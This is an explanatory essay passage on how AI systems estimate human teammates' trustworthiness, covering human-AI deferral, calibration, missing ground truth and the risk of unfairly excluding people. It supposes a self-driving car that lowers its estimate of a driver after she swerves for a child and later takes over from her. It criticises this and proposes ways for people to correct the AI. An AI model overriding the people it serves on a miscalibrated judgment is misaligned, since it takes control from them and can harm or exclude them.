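If whether the doctor is right depends on what she knows about her patients, the system cannot calculate when she will be right from scans alone, however many it has. This limit is awkward because such knowledge is one of the best reasons to have a person in the team. Nalisnick and colleagues also point out that a system that knew everything about how the team's members behave could make the predictions itself and would not need the team.

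A system that combines its answer with the doctor's, instead of choosing between them, still has to judge how far to rely on hers. It receives her answer, "fracture", but not whether she considers a fracture 55% or 99% likely. Nalisnick and colleagues prove that two existing methods of combining answers therefore lose some of what she knows. The system could ask how sure she is, but people are often poor at putting a number on their confidence.

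A more practical remedy is to let her claim the patients she knows well. The system can then reach 94.5% without any information about their histories. This requires her self-confidence to be accurate enough that she can tell which half a patient belongs to.

The same limit applies to the car. Suppose the driver sees a child step off the kerb, which the cameras miss, and she ignores the car's instruction to stay in her lane. The car records a refusal and lowers its estimate of her willingness. The next time, it may take over when only she can see the danger.

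### Objections to machines judging people

Lee and See define trust as requiring vulnerability, and an AI may have nothing to lose. A collision can kill the driver, while the same software keeps running in other cars. The agents in Chen's game could "die", but only under its rules. Centeio Jorge notes that some researchers reject the word "trust" for an AI's estimates and prefer "expectation" or "reliability".

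Whether we call the AI's judgment "trust" matters less than whose losses the AI takes into account. The driver and her passengers have goals and something to lose, and the car's estimate affects what happens to them. Artificial trust is therefore a judgment the AI makes on behalf of vulnerable people. It is narrower than the attitude Lee and See describe, but still worth calibrating.

The objection does identify a practical weakness. If an AI has nothing to lose, its caution depends entirely on the costs its designers give it. Suppose that in Chu and Huang's example a failed third job really costs 24, not 12. An AI that calculates correctly from the figure of 12 will still delegate after an early success, with an expected loss of 6.36, when it could have paid 3.5 for the backup. Someone who stood to lose the money would have a reason to question the figure.

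Another objection is that nobody can check whether an AI has judged a person correctly. Centeio Jorge calls the lack of ground truth the central challenge for artificial trust. Researchers cannot look up someone's true benevolence, and people's ratings of themselves may be wrong. Researchers who choose both the definition of a trait and the cues for it may also confirm their own assumptions.

This objection is strong against scores for character but weaker against predictions about particular tasks. If a car gives a 78% chance that the driver will stay in her lane, its developers can record whether she does and calculate a Brier score over many predictions. Centeio Jorge suggests comparing a model with a simple baseline that trusts everyone equally. If the model cannot beat the baseline, its estimates of hidden traits add nothing useful.

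Whenever the car takes over, nobody finds out whether the driver would have coped, so the car will have few records of how she performs when it distrusts her. Developers can collect some of the missing outcomes in a simulator, or by leaving people in control when a mistake would do little harm. Distrust may also change how people behave. Centeio Jorge expects someone who thinks a robot distrusts them to cooperate less, which would make the robot's low estimate of them accurate.

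The most serious objection is that an AI may wrongly class people as untrustworthy. Centeio Jorge warns that a system that infers willingness from behaviour could exclude people who have disabilities, communicate unusually or come from other cultures. It could also take tasks away from someone until she loses the chance to improve, and an employer could reuse her score from one task to judge her in general.

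The capability-matching example shows how one piece of bad luck can have this effect. After the person fails the 0.6 task, the robot's trust in her for such tasks is 0.25, so it stops giving them to her. She still does tasks that require 0.3 and succeeds at every one, which shows that her capability is at least 0.3 but not whether it reaches 0.6. However many she completes, the robot's trust in her for the harder task can never rise above 0.30, which is too low for her to get it again, even if she could do it easily.

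She can regain the robot's trust only if it sometimes gives her a harder task than its estimate of her would justify. One success at the harder task would then raise its trust from 0.30 to 0.50, and a second would raise it to 0.74, which is enough for the robot to start assigning her such tasks again. Centeio Jorge likewise suggests that systems sometimes depart from their current estimates to keep learning about people. This does little harm when a failure only means lifting a part again, but it is dangerous when a failure means a collision.

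Where trials are too dangerous, people need another way to correct the AI's judgment of them. Centeio Jorge recommends that they be able to see and change the AI's recommendations, and to report when they think it has misjudged them. The driver who swerved for the child could then tell the car why she ignored its instruction, and the car could stop counting that refusal when it estimates her willingness. Centeio Jorge also proposes that no one be consistently left out of a task without their consent.
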